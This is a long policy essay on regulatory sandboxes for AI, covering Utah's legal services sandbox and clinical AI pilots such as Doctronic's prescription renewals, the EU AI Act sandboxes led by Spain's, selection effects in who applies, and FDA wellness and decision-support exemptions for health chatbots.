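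Defenders reply that ordinary legislation is too slow. Wolf-Georg Ringe, another law professor, argued in 2023 that the EU's AI Act was partly out of date before it became law, because its authors conceived it before ChatGPT. A regulator can change the terms of a sandbox quickly, and testing can reveal a danger before a product reaches the whole market. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) adds that regulators can watch where risks appear and adjust the requirements to match.

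The Philippine central bank provides a good example of this kind of learning. In 2004 it allowed two telecoms companies to offer mobile money when no rules covered it. The bank supervised them closely and issued guidelines on electronic money five years later. Allen could fairly answer that regulators can also write good rules after talking to companies, without a trial.

Allen also doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify loosening any rules for it. That part of the article is now dated because it relies on examples from 2024, such as a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but the objection to the evidence doesn't depend on it. Answering that objection would require comparing losses among customers of sandbox firms with losses among customers of similar firms outside the sandbox, which the funding studies don't attempt.

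### Counting complaints in Utah

Utah came closer to measuring harm. The state's Supreme Court, which regulates the practice of law, opened a sandbox for legal services in August 2020. US states generally allow only lawyers to give legal advice and own law firms. The sandbox let software, trained non-lawyers and companies owned by non-lawyers offer legal services. Utah has since made individual agreements with companies that use AI in medicine.

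An office set up by the court graded applicants' risk mainly by who would do the legal work. A law firm with outside investors was low risk, since lawyers still advised the clients. Services provided by software or non-lawyers were medium risk if a lawyer was involved and high risk if not. The office monitored higher-risk services more closely.

Participants had to report how many services they delivered and what complaints they received. The office looked for three kinds of harm: a wrong or unsuitable legal result, a failure to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of a service the client didn't need. Its reports showed thousands of services delivered for each complaint of harm.

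People often can't recognise these harms. For example, a tenant might use a program to answer an eviction notice, and the program might leave out that the landlord had ignored a serious leak, which would have been a good defence. The tenant would lose and move out without complaining, quite possibly believing that the case was hopeless and that the program was easy to use.

Complaint counts can make the more harmful of two providers look safer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a software provider delivers 10,000 services and harms 200 clients. One in ten of those clients notices the harm, and one in five of those who notice complains. The regulator receives four complaints, or one for every 2,500 services, although the true rate of harm is one in 50. Now suppose a provider staffed by people also delivers 10,000 services but harms only 100 clients. Half of them notice, because someone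 explained the case to them, and again one in five of those complains. The regulator receives ten complaints about this provider, two and a half times as many as about the software provider, even though it harmed half as many clients.

Complaints are still worth collecting, since a sudden increase at one provider is probably meaningful. But a regulator that wants to know the rate of harm has to look at the work itself. If a lawyer read 200 randomly chosen files from the software provider in this example, about four would contain a harmful mistake. Complaints from all 10,000 services revealed about the same number, and they depended on clients noticing the mistakes.

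Even a reliable rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, and ordinary lawyers don't report their mistakes per service delivered. Many people who use cheap legal software would otherwise have had no help, so a provider can be worse than a good lawyer and still leave its clients better off.

The court later narrowed the programme, asking participants to show that they offered something new and reached people whom lawyers weren't serving. Many early participants had been fairly conventional law firms with outside owners or investors, so the change had more to do with whom the sandbox was helping than with any recorded rise in harm. The office graded law firms with outside investors as the safest participants, so removing them would also raise the share of high-risk providers, even if no provider became more dangerous.

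### What the EU's AI sandboxes offer

The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. An amendment moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

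A developer and the national authority first agree on a plan for the test's aims, methods, timetable and safeguards. The authority gives advice as the work proceeds. If it finds a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that the developer can't reduce, it can suspend or end the test, and it must inform the AI Office. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. Other authorities must take the report into account favourably when they check whether the system complies with the act, but the report doesn't certify the system.

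Sandboxes under the AI Act offer less relief from rules than Britain's. The FCA could let a firm do something it otherwise had no permission to do. The AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so there is usually no official approval for a sandbox to speed up or postpone. The protection from fines may also matter very little for tests that stay in the laboratory, because most of the act's duties begin only when a system goes on the market.

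Other laws continue to apply. If a recruitment system wrongly rejects a real applicant during a sandbox trial, the applicant can still sue the developer, and some critics think this liability will deter developers. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* suggests requiring participants to carry insurance that compensates third parties. This seems better than removing liability, which would leave the injured person to bear the loss. But it depends on insurers covering untested AI systems at an affordable price, which is less certain now that many are seeking to exclude AI from their policies.

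### One sandbox in 27 countries

In May 2026, Spain was the only one of the 27 EU member states with a working AI sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists Denmark's as operational. The discrepancy may reflect different definitions of a sandbox, since Denmark's data protection authority runs one for projects in which AI raises privacy questions.

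*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* surveyed public plans as of June 2025. Besides Spain, five countries were setting up a sandbox, four had announced firm intentions, and 16 had published no detailed plan. These figures cover 26 of the 27 member states and omit Greece. The Commission was late too. It published a draft of the detailed rules in December 2025 but had not adopted them by April 2026, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026).

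Spain's sandbox received 44 applications, and officials chose 12 systems, all of them high-risk. The systems included tools for rating people's credit, transcribing emergency calls, recognising faces, checking job applications against the requirements of a post, and monitoring patients by telephone. Officials deliberately picked a varied group to learn about many sectors. The 100% high-risk share clearly resulted from how they selected the systems, so we can't infer from it whether developers were using the sandbox to avoid scrutiny.

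The programme had three stages: training on the law, adapting the systems to it, and checking whether they complied. It ended on 12 June 2026 with diplomas for the 11 systems that had completed it, as Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced in *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The authority also published technical guides that any company can use, which partly answers the complaint that sandboxes help only the companies selected for them. The announcement doesn't explain why the twelfth system dropped out or report how many incidents or failed checks there were.

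Spain plans new calls for applicants. Until one opens or another country starts its own sandbox, the EU may have no AI Act sandbox running.

Future sandboxes may not have the same mix of systems as Spain's. Genicot (2025) asks which systems the sandboxes are for, since the act doesn't expressly restrict them to high-risk ones. If one country filled its sandbox with medical devices and another with office chatbots, we could learn very little about which one supervised better by comparing their incident rates.

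### Choosing the easiest sandbox

Marcelin's briefing says developers might engage in "sandbox arbitrage" by seeking out the least strict country, because some authorities will have more staff and money than others. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* presents this as more likely.

The AI Act may tempt developers to seek out lenient sandboxes, because the Commission's detailed rules are supposed to give sandbox participation the same legal effect everywhere in the EU. A developer that expected difficulty with Spain's regulator could take its system to a more relaxed authority in another member state and then use the exit report in Spain.

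Neither work gives an example of this happening with AI, and there could hardly be one yet, because developers have had almost no sandboxes to choose between. Experience in finance doesn't suggest a rush to sandboxes. Arizona's fintech sandbox had no federal competitor, but Allen found that by April 2025 it had one current participant and 13 former ones from the previous five years. The comparison is imperfect, because a waiver from one state is of limited use to a company that wants customers in all 50, whereas an EU exit report should count in 27 countries.

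Developers also gain little from finding a lenient AI sandbox, because no authority can waive the AI Act or certify a system. A country could still attract developers with quick decisions, free computing power or ready-made test data. Competing on service in this way is harmless unless the authority is also lenient with the systems it attracts.

Common rules would narrow the differences. The European Commission says its draft regulation on AI sandboxes is partly meant to avoid fragmentation. In September 2026 it also proposed a recommendation on sandboxes of every kind, which Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on common principles on 4 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation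 isn't binding, and its request that governments keep administrative burdens low won't help an authority that wants to be stricter than its neighbours.

### Who gets in

Regulators refused most applicants to both the British and Spanish programmes. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators that opened applications in 2020 for trials in several countries at once, also refused most of its applicants. Applicants to the network had to meet the requirements of every country where they wanted to operate.

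| Programme | Applied | Admitted | Ran or finished a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| British FCA, first year | 146 | 50 (34%) | 41 |
| Spanish AI sandbox | 44 | 12 (27%) | 11 |
| Global Financial Innovation Network | 38 | 9 (24%) | 2 |

A sandbox can turn away a safe product. The Spanish authority gave 20% of the marks for innovation or technical complexity, so a safe but conventional system could lose to a more innovative or complex one. The FCA also turned away firms that didn't need a sandbox. Access to the AI sandboxes is free for small companies, but some may never apply because they can't spare the staff or afford the legal advice that an application requires.

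Developers also choose whether to apply, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* suggests that some will stay away because they fear what regulators would find if they looked closely. A company whose hiring tool keeps scoring women lower than men has little to gain from showing it to an authority that can halt the test, especially if the company could assess the tool itself and keep the results private. When the inspection is thorough and the waiver is small, the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay away, and the sandbox fills with more careful ones. This is the opposite of the adverse selection that worries insurers.

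A regulator's choices can strengthen this effect. Suppose 100 high-risk systems are ready for testing and 20 of them have a serious flaw. Forty developers apply, but only four of their systems are flawed, because most developers with a flawed system did not apply. The regulator spots and rejects three of those four, then admits ten of the remaining systems. Through selection alone, the sandbox now holds at most one flawed system out of ten, while the 90 systems outside include at least 19 flawed ones, or 21%.

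A good safety record in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that its relaxed rules would be safe for everyone, and it is weaker still when few systems take part. Even if each of the 12 Spanish systems had a one-in-ten chance of causing a serious incident during its trial, there would be a 28% chance of seeing none. The authority would learn more by also following the 32 refused applicants. It already knows who they are, and some of their systems have presumably gone on sale or will.

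### Testing outside the sandbox

The AI Act also allows developers who don't want close supervision by a regulator to test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The 2026 amendment extended this option from the act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. Member states may also permit such tests for AI in another group of products governed by sector-specific rules, after adopting a framework for the tests and notifying the Commission.

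These tests have safeguards of their own. The developer needs a testing plan and must ask the market surveillance authority for approval, and the authority can inspect without warning. Participants generally have to give informed consent. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. But the authority doesn't have to advise the developer or write an exit report, and no annual report describes what went wrong and what regulators learned. The main public record is an entry in an EU database, with some exceptions.

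A company in a hurry may well prefer this route. A cautious start-up might accept a slower trial in return for free advice, while a large company with its own lawyers may see little point in it. Each company's choice reflects its resources and patience, and possibly its confidence in the system.

National authorities must send the AI Office annual reports on their sandboxes, covering incidents and lessons learned, and publish at least a summary. Individual exit reports become public only if the developer agrees. The EU will therefore know most about the systems whose developers volunteered for supervision. To find out whether developers of riskier systems are choosing to test outside the sandbox, authorities would need to record the same details for those tests, including the type of system, the number of people exposed and any serious incidents, and publish the two sets of figures together.

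## Utah's clinical AI pilots

Utah publishes its contracts with companies that test medical AI, so anyone can check what each company has promised to do and report. Each contract, called a regulatory mitigation agreement, temporarily waives or softens specific state rules for one company's AI product. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates the terms, and the agency that enforces the rules must agree to them. For medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

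The office's first prescription agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI handles renewals. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets normally needs a doctor or another licensed prescriber to authorise more. Doctronic wants its AI to authorise renewals without a doctor checking each request. They signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service went live that December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The public announcement followed in January.

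### What the state gave up

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties have signed despite its title. The licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed AI authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It also relaxed some telehealth rules. For example, the AI doesn't have to produce medical records for its patients.

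The division also won't discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still apply, and injured patients can still sue. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. The waiver lasts 12 months unless the office extends it. Either side can end it earlier for any reason, and the protection stops as soon as one of them gives notice.

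Doctronic tried to limit patients' right to sue through its terms of service. The terms stated that the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship and that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who had a serious bleed after a prescription was wrongly renewed might therefore have had to fight over the terms before a court considered the mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to these clauses in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, about five months after patients had started using the service.

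### How a renewal works

The patient first creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Doctronic checks the photo against Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is still working. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a doctor. It can't change a dose or start a new drug. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI.

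The original list of permitted drugs had 192 entries. Many were mundane, such as vitamin E and laxatives, but the list also included antidepressants, birth control pills and drugs that prevent blood clots. It excluded controlled substances and injections. The office said in its May memo that the list also left out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That exclusion had gaps, since the office proposed in the same memo to require a recent blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list.

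The agreement loosens human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and what users complained about. The report also includes a random sample of cases with patients' identities removed. The company must report any harm to a patient that it learns of.

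The original agreement listed the rates Doctronic had to track but didn't set a passing threshold for any of them. Whether the AI agreed with physicians 90% or 99% of the time at the end of phase 1, the agreement had no standard for deciding if that was good enough to continue.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

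At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. Physicians would agree with about 655 of those recommendations and want more information about the other 65. The AI would escalate the remaining 280 requests, including about 87 that physicians think it could have handled itself.

Neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have published the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small. If physicians had reviewed only 100 recommended renewals, the 91% result would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 84% to 95%, and the sample would provide very little evidence about rare harms.

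The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. When one of them asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. But the second review could only raise the AI's score, because it covered only cases the first physician hadn't approved. Sending some approved renewals to a second physician would have shown whether the first reviewers were too lenient.

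The second reviewers usually disagreed with the first reviewers' requests for more information. Doctors evidently differ about how much they need to know before renewing a prescription, so their rate of agreement with each other is a better benchmark for the AI than 100%, though it still depends on the physicians and the cases. In slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, officials reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

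A bigger weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient has started fainting but doesn't mention it, and the AI never asks. The AI recommends another 90 days of blood pressure tablets, the physician sees an uneventful history and agrees, and the case counts as a success. An independent doctor reading the same record would probably agree too. Re-interviewing a sample of patients from scratch would better test whether the AI asks the right questions.

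The state has little evidence about what happened to patients afterwards. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

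As with the complaints in Utah's legal services sandbox, a lack of reports may mean that nobody connected a harm to the service. If a patient's kidneys slowly deteriorate, another clinic may find the damage months later without knowing that an AI renewed the prescription. The office also had no robust evidence yet that patients took their medicine more regularly or got it sooner, because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

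Doctronic will be tempted to loosen the system to reduce unnecessary escalations. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. In the example of 1,000 requests, loosening the system enough to approve the 87 it escalated unnecessarily could also lead it to approve some of the 193 that physicians thought it was right to escalate. The office said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce overcaution. If Doctronic tunes the system, the first results will describe an older version.

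### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, before the state published these results, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also disagreed that renewing a prescription is routine paperwork, because a doctor may need to change the dose, check for new side effects or stop the drug. They warned that patients who keep renewing without such a check can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

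In a May letter to the office, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) also argued that renewals often require judgment about whether a patient's condition has changed. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), whose 163,000 members work or train in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied to the board's letter a day later in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had vetted the proposal before launch and prompted many changes. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that it had written the letter outside a public meeting.

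The reply was a decent answer to the demand for an immediate halt. If physicians carefully review and approve every renewal, the pilot shouldn't be much more dangerous than an ordinary online clinic. But the board was also worried about later phases, in which most renewals would reach the pharmacy without an individual check. Results from phase 1 can't show whether those phases would be safe, because in phase 1 physicians can catch the AI's mistakes before they affect patients.

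The office made a better argument in its May memo, comparing Doctronic with the care patients already get. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at each one. Utah pharmacists can already give some patients an emergency refill without a prescriber's permission. The office also cited an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so making renewals difficult is also dangerous.

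The office conceded that this comparison had limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, while Doctronic's AI has only a text conversation and a list of dispensed drugs. Missing information also matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. Surescripts can show that a patient collected metformin, a diabetes drug, in March, but it won't show an April blood test that would make a doctor reconsider the dose.

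Requiring access to each patient's full health record would deal with part of this problem. The office decided against it, partly because an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and may have no record that Doctronic can retrieve. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both. This seems a reasonable compromise while physicians check every renewal, but it will be harder to defend if they stop.

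The memo also addressed several concerns that medical and pharmacy board members had raised about particular drugs. The office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding before every renewal and send any worrying answer to a physician. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would need to see a physician after 60 days and then every quarter. So although the state rejected the suspension, the board's criticism probably made the pilot safer.

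### The federal regulator stays out

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws both technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's decision not to intervene. That decision doesn't mean the FDA has found the AI safe, and the agency could reverse it. Utah officials say their agreements don't limit the FDA's authority over medical products and software.

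### Stricter terms for the next companies

By October 2026 the office had four other clinical pilots. Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, August AI also handles renewals, and Nolla Health treats acne. Expect Fitness offers screening and exercises, which *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes as part of postpartum physical therapy. According to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026), the three pilots announced in October could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

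Nolla's AI assesses a patient's skin and recommends a new drug, which is riskier than renewing a prescription. The office limited it to adults with milder acne and to treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, a much stronger pill, or treat anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla also forbids the company to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Doctronic had a clause of this kind in its terms of service. Nolla had to show the office its terms before launch. The contract also lets outside auditors vetted by the office check the company's figures, using data that doesn't identify patients.

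The review rules have also become more specific. The table compares three pilots using their agreements and official summaries, including the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A "hard stop" is a rule that forces the AI to hand the case to a person.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of nearly 200 common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | Assessing acne and prescribing for it |
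| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | One physician | One physician | Two independent physicians |
| Cases before review can loosen | Originally 250 in total, now 250 in each group of drugs | 250 | Hundreds |
| Agreement required | No figure in the original contract | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91% would have failed Legion's test, as would the 97% it reached after a second review. The companies may count agreement differently, but the comparison shows how much the choice of pass mark matters. Legion must also exceed 99% on its next 1,000 requests before moving to random checks, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

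The new rule for Doctronic's drug groups is an improvement. Under the old one, 250 easy renewals of cholesterol and allergy drugs could have allowed the AI to renew anticoagulants without prior review. If the groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, Doctronic will need 2,250 prescriptions, 250 for each class, before every class can move to phase 2. The class for preventing blood clots has only five drugs, so it may take a long time to qualify. The office must still approve each move, and it has also removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from Doctronic's list.

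Officials now also require companies to have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to insure themselves. Explicit coverage matters because many insurers are trying to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Self-insurance is less reassuring, since a start-up that causes several serious injuries may not have enough money to pay for them.

The office also says that a licensed physician's name appears on every prescription and that the licensing standards for those physicians are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's original agreement, which shielded a doctor from discipline for merely being the named prescriber. The parties may have changed this clause. If they haven't, a patient could be unable to get the licensing division to act against the doctor named on the prescription.

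Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, had raised a similar problem in March in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026). She credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards but found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, as TechTarget reports. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an AI tool after regulators have accepted it, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did. Utah has since put Mello on its advisory group for healthcare AI.

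### Still in phase 1

Doctronic was still in phase 1 in early November 2026. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. The original 12-month term ended in October, so the office has presumably extended it.

Almost a year after launch, the pilot had only tested an AI that advises doctors on renewals, although news coverage often describes the AI as renewing prescriptions on its own. The slow progress suggests that the pilot's phases do constrain Doctronic. The Canadian securities regulators who kept extending exemptions for crypto platforms had no comparable sequence of tests.

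### A draft law for AI that acts first

On 24 November 2026 the office published draft legislation for the 2027 session, written with state representative Dave Shallenberger. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft would sort clinical AI into three classes by what a system does before a clinician decides. An assistive system might draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but it takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system can act first, with a provider checking afterwards, as long as it follows an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses or treatment decisions, including prescriptions, without meaningful review.

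"Meaningful review" means that a licensed provider evaluates each output for the specific patient before it reaches them. A doctor who approves a general protocol in advance hasn't meaningfully reviewed the renewals that the AI later issues.

Under these definitions, Doctronic's system would change category as the pilot progressed, even if the software stayed the same. It is assistive in phase 1, because a physician must approve each renewal. In phase 2 it would be directive, because the physician reviews renewals only afterwards. In phase 3 it would probably count as autonomous, because at least 90% of renewals would go through without a physician ever seeing them.

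The office describes the draft as "not set in stone", and it had no bill number when published. Software that authorises a prescription already needs a waiver from the licensing rules, while software that drafts a doctor's notes generally doesn't. The proposal would make this division permanent policy by confining AI that acts before a clinician's review to mitigation agreements. The sandbox would then contain nearly all of the state's lawful autonomous prescribing, and its high share of risky systems would result from the state deliberately placing them there.

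### Who ends up in the pilots

Any AI company hindered by a state rule can apply to the office's sandbox, but clinical products dominate it. Officials acknowledge this concentration and say it exists because medicine is heavily regulated and its rules lag far behind what the tools can do.

Within medicine, though, the office selects fairly safe tasks. It has excluded emergency care, unstable patients and controlled substances, and it says it is less willing to test a product when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse. The pilots therefore combine an unusual degree of planned autonomy with mostly low-risk treatments, such as acne cream, where a mistake is usually fixable. Anticoagulants are the clearest exception to this low-risk pattern.

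Close inspection should discourage some careless companies from applying, as in the EU's AI sandboxes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to give officials their insurance policy and a version of the product for adversarial testing. Applicants using generative AI must also list the cases they used in their own adversarial tests.

The sandbox may attract business from elsewhere. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they chose Utah partly for its mature sandbox and friendliness to technology. The waiver let Doctronic start a new activity rather than move an existing AI prescribing business from a stricter state, so this doesn't look like classic regulatory arbitrage. New activity can add to total risk even when the supervision is good.

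Much less is known about the patients. The office acknowledged in May that an "unknown self-selection bias in users" made it hard to judge the safety of AI renewals. People without a regular doctor have the most to gain from Doctronic, and they may have gone longest without a blood test or examination. The service may also appeal to busy, healthy people who take one familiar drug. The two groups would have very different rates of harm under the same AI. Recording each patient's age, number of medicines, time since last seeing a doctor and any reason given for not sharing health records would help distinguish them.

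The office will soon have more pilots to monitor. It mentioned about 40 new pilot proposals in its slides for the medical board. If it approved half of them and every company reported monthly, it would have about 25 clinical pilots and 300 reports a year to read. Outside evaluators can do some of that work, but someone at the office still has to decide when a pattern is worrying enough to stop a pilot.

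The pilots also cover only a small part of what the companies do. Doctronic said in its application that its free health chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats. The mitigation agreement doesn't cover that chatbot, so the state receives monthly reports on a few supervised renewals but not on the far more numerous conversations about people's symptoms.

### Texas and the federal proposal

Other states offer similar waivers. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas among the states with active sandboxes and says it is still unsettled who has authority over clinical AI there. Those states could easily see a dispute like the one between Utah's AI office and its medical board. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, created the state's programme and allows tests of up to 36 months. Doctronic has already talked to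 regulators in Arizona.

The federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules, which Utah cannot grant. Such a waiver could give a company like Doctronic written conditions and an end date in place of an informal signal from the FDA.

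## Health chatbots and software outside US device review

Utah's pilots go ahead partly because the FDA has chosen not to intervene. Much other health software doesn't depend on that choice, because it isn't legally a medical device. Federal law classifies a product mainly by what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease is a device and normally needs FDA authorisation before it goes on sale, while one intended to help people relax may need no review, even if it runs on the same software.

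### Two ways out of the device rules

In December 2016 Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as its purpose is unrelated to disease. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives doctors and nurses recommendations about their patients.

Decision support software must meet four conditions to stay outside US device review. It can't analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It must work with medical information, such as patient data and trusted references, and support the clinician's decision without directing it, according to the CITI Program, a research training provider. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from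 FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A program that reads chest scans fails the first condition, but one that suggests a blood pressure drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion could qualify.

The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions on 6 January 2026. It will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The agency didn't ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that neither document mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as a way to promote AI innovation.

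A chatbot for the public can't use the decision support exclusion, because software that advises patients or their carers generally remains a device. Its maker can instead stay outside device review by limiting it to wellness uses or claiming no health purpose.

To count as a general wellness product, software must have only a wellness purpose and pose a low risk. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives helping users manage stress as an example of an acceptable claim, and helping treat an anxiety disorder as an unacceptable one. A claim can name a disease if it is carefully worded. For example, an app that records sleep, work and exercise may advertise that these habits, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".

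### The same conversation under two labels

Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same language model. One advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression, and the other advertises its chatbot as support for wellbeing and managing stress. A user tells each chatbot about weeks of bad sleep and a feeling that nothing is worth doing. Both ask about the user's day, teach a breathing exercise and suggest calling a friend.

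| Duty to the FDA | Marketed to treat depression | Marketed to support wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Get authorisation before sale | Yes, probably with clinical trial evidence | No |
| Register the company and list the product | Yes | No |
| Follow device labelling rules | Yes | No |
| Run a quality management system | Yes | No |
| Report deaths and serious injuries linked to the product | Yes | No |

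The second company has no duties under the device rules if its software is purely for wellness. In borderline cases, the FDA says it doesn't intend to check whether a low-risk wellness product is a device or, if it is, whether it complies with those rules. The agency also warns that being covered by this policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

The last row matters most for monitoring. If a user of the first chatbot attempts suicide after a conversation that may have contributed, the company has to consider reporting it to the FDA, whereas the second company could read an identical transcript and not report it.

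Careful marketing may not be enough to keep a chatbot in the wellness category. The guidance also disqualifies products whose interface or functions include treatment guidance for managing a medical condition. That passage appears among rules for wearable sensors, so it's unclear how the FDA would apply it to conversation. Marketing is easier to control than a chatbot's answers, because a company can't check in advance everything the chatbot will say to someone who mentions depression.

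The low-risk test is also hard to apply to chatbots. A product fails if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology that may be unsafe without specific controls. The FDA's examples of risky products include sunlamps, lasers, implants and electrical brain stimulation. A chatbot that talks to suicidal people could arguably fail on the third criterion, but the guidance gives no example of harm caused by words.

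A company that wants to make a medical claim before it has authorisation can now apply to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. Under the pilot, the agency can choose not to enforce some requirements for devices that Medicare providers use in certain supervised outpatient care, including care for depression and anxiety. It expects participants to register, report problems and later seek full authorisation. It plans to admit about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas and announced the first participant in July 2026. Like Utah's supervised pilots, TEMPO will produce good records on a small number of products.

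### Where people take their problems

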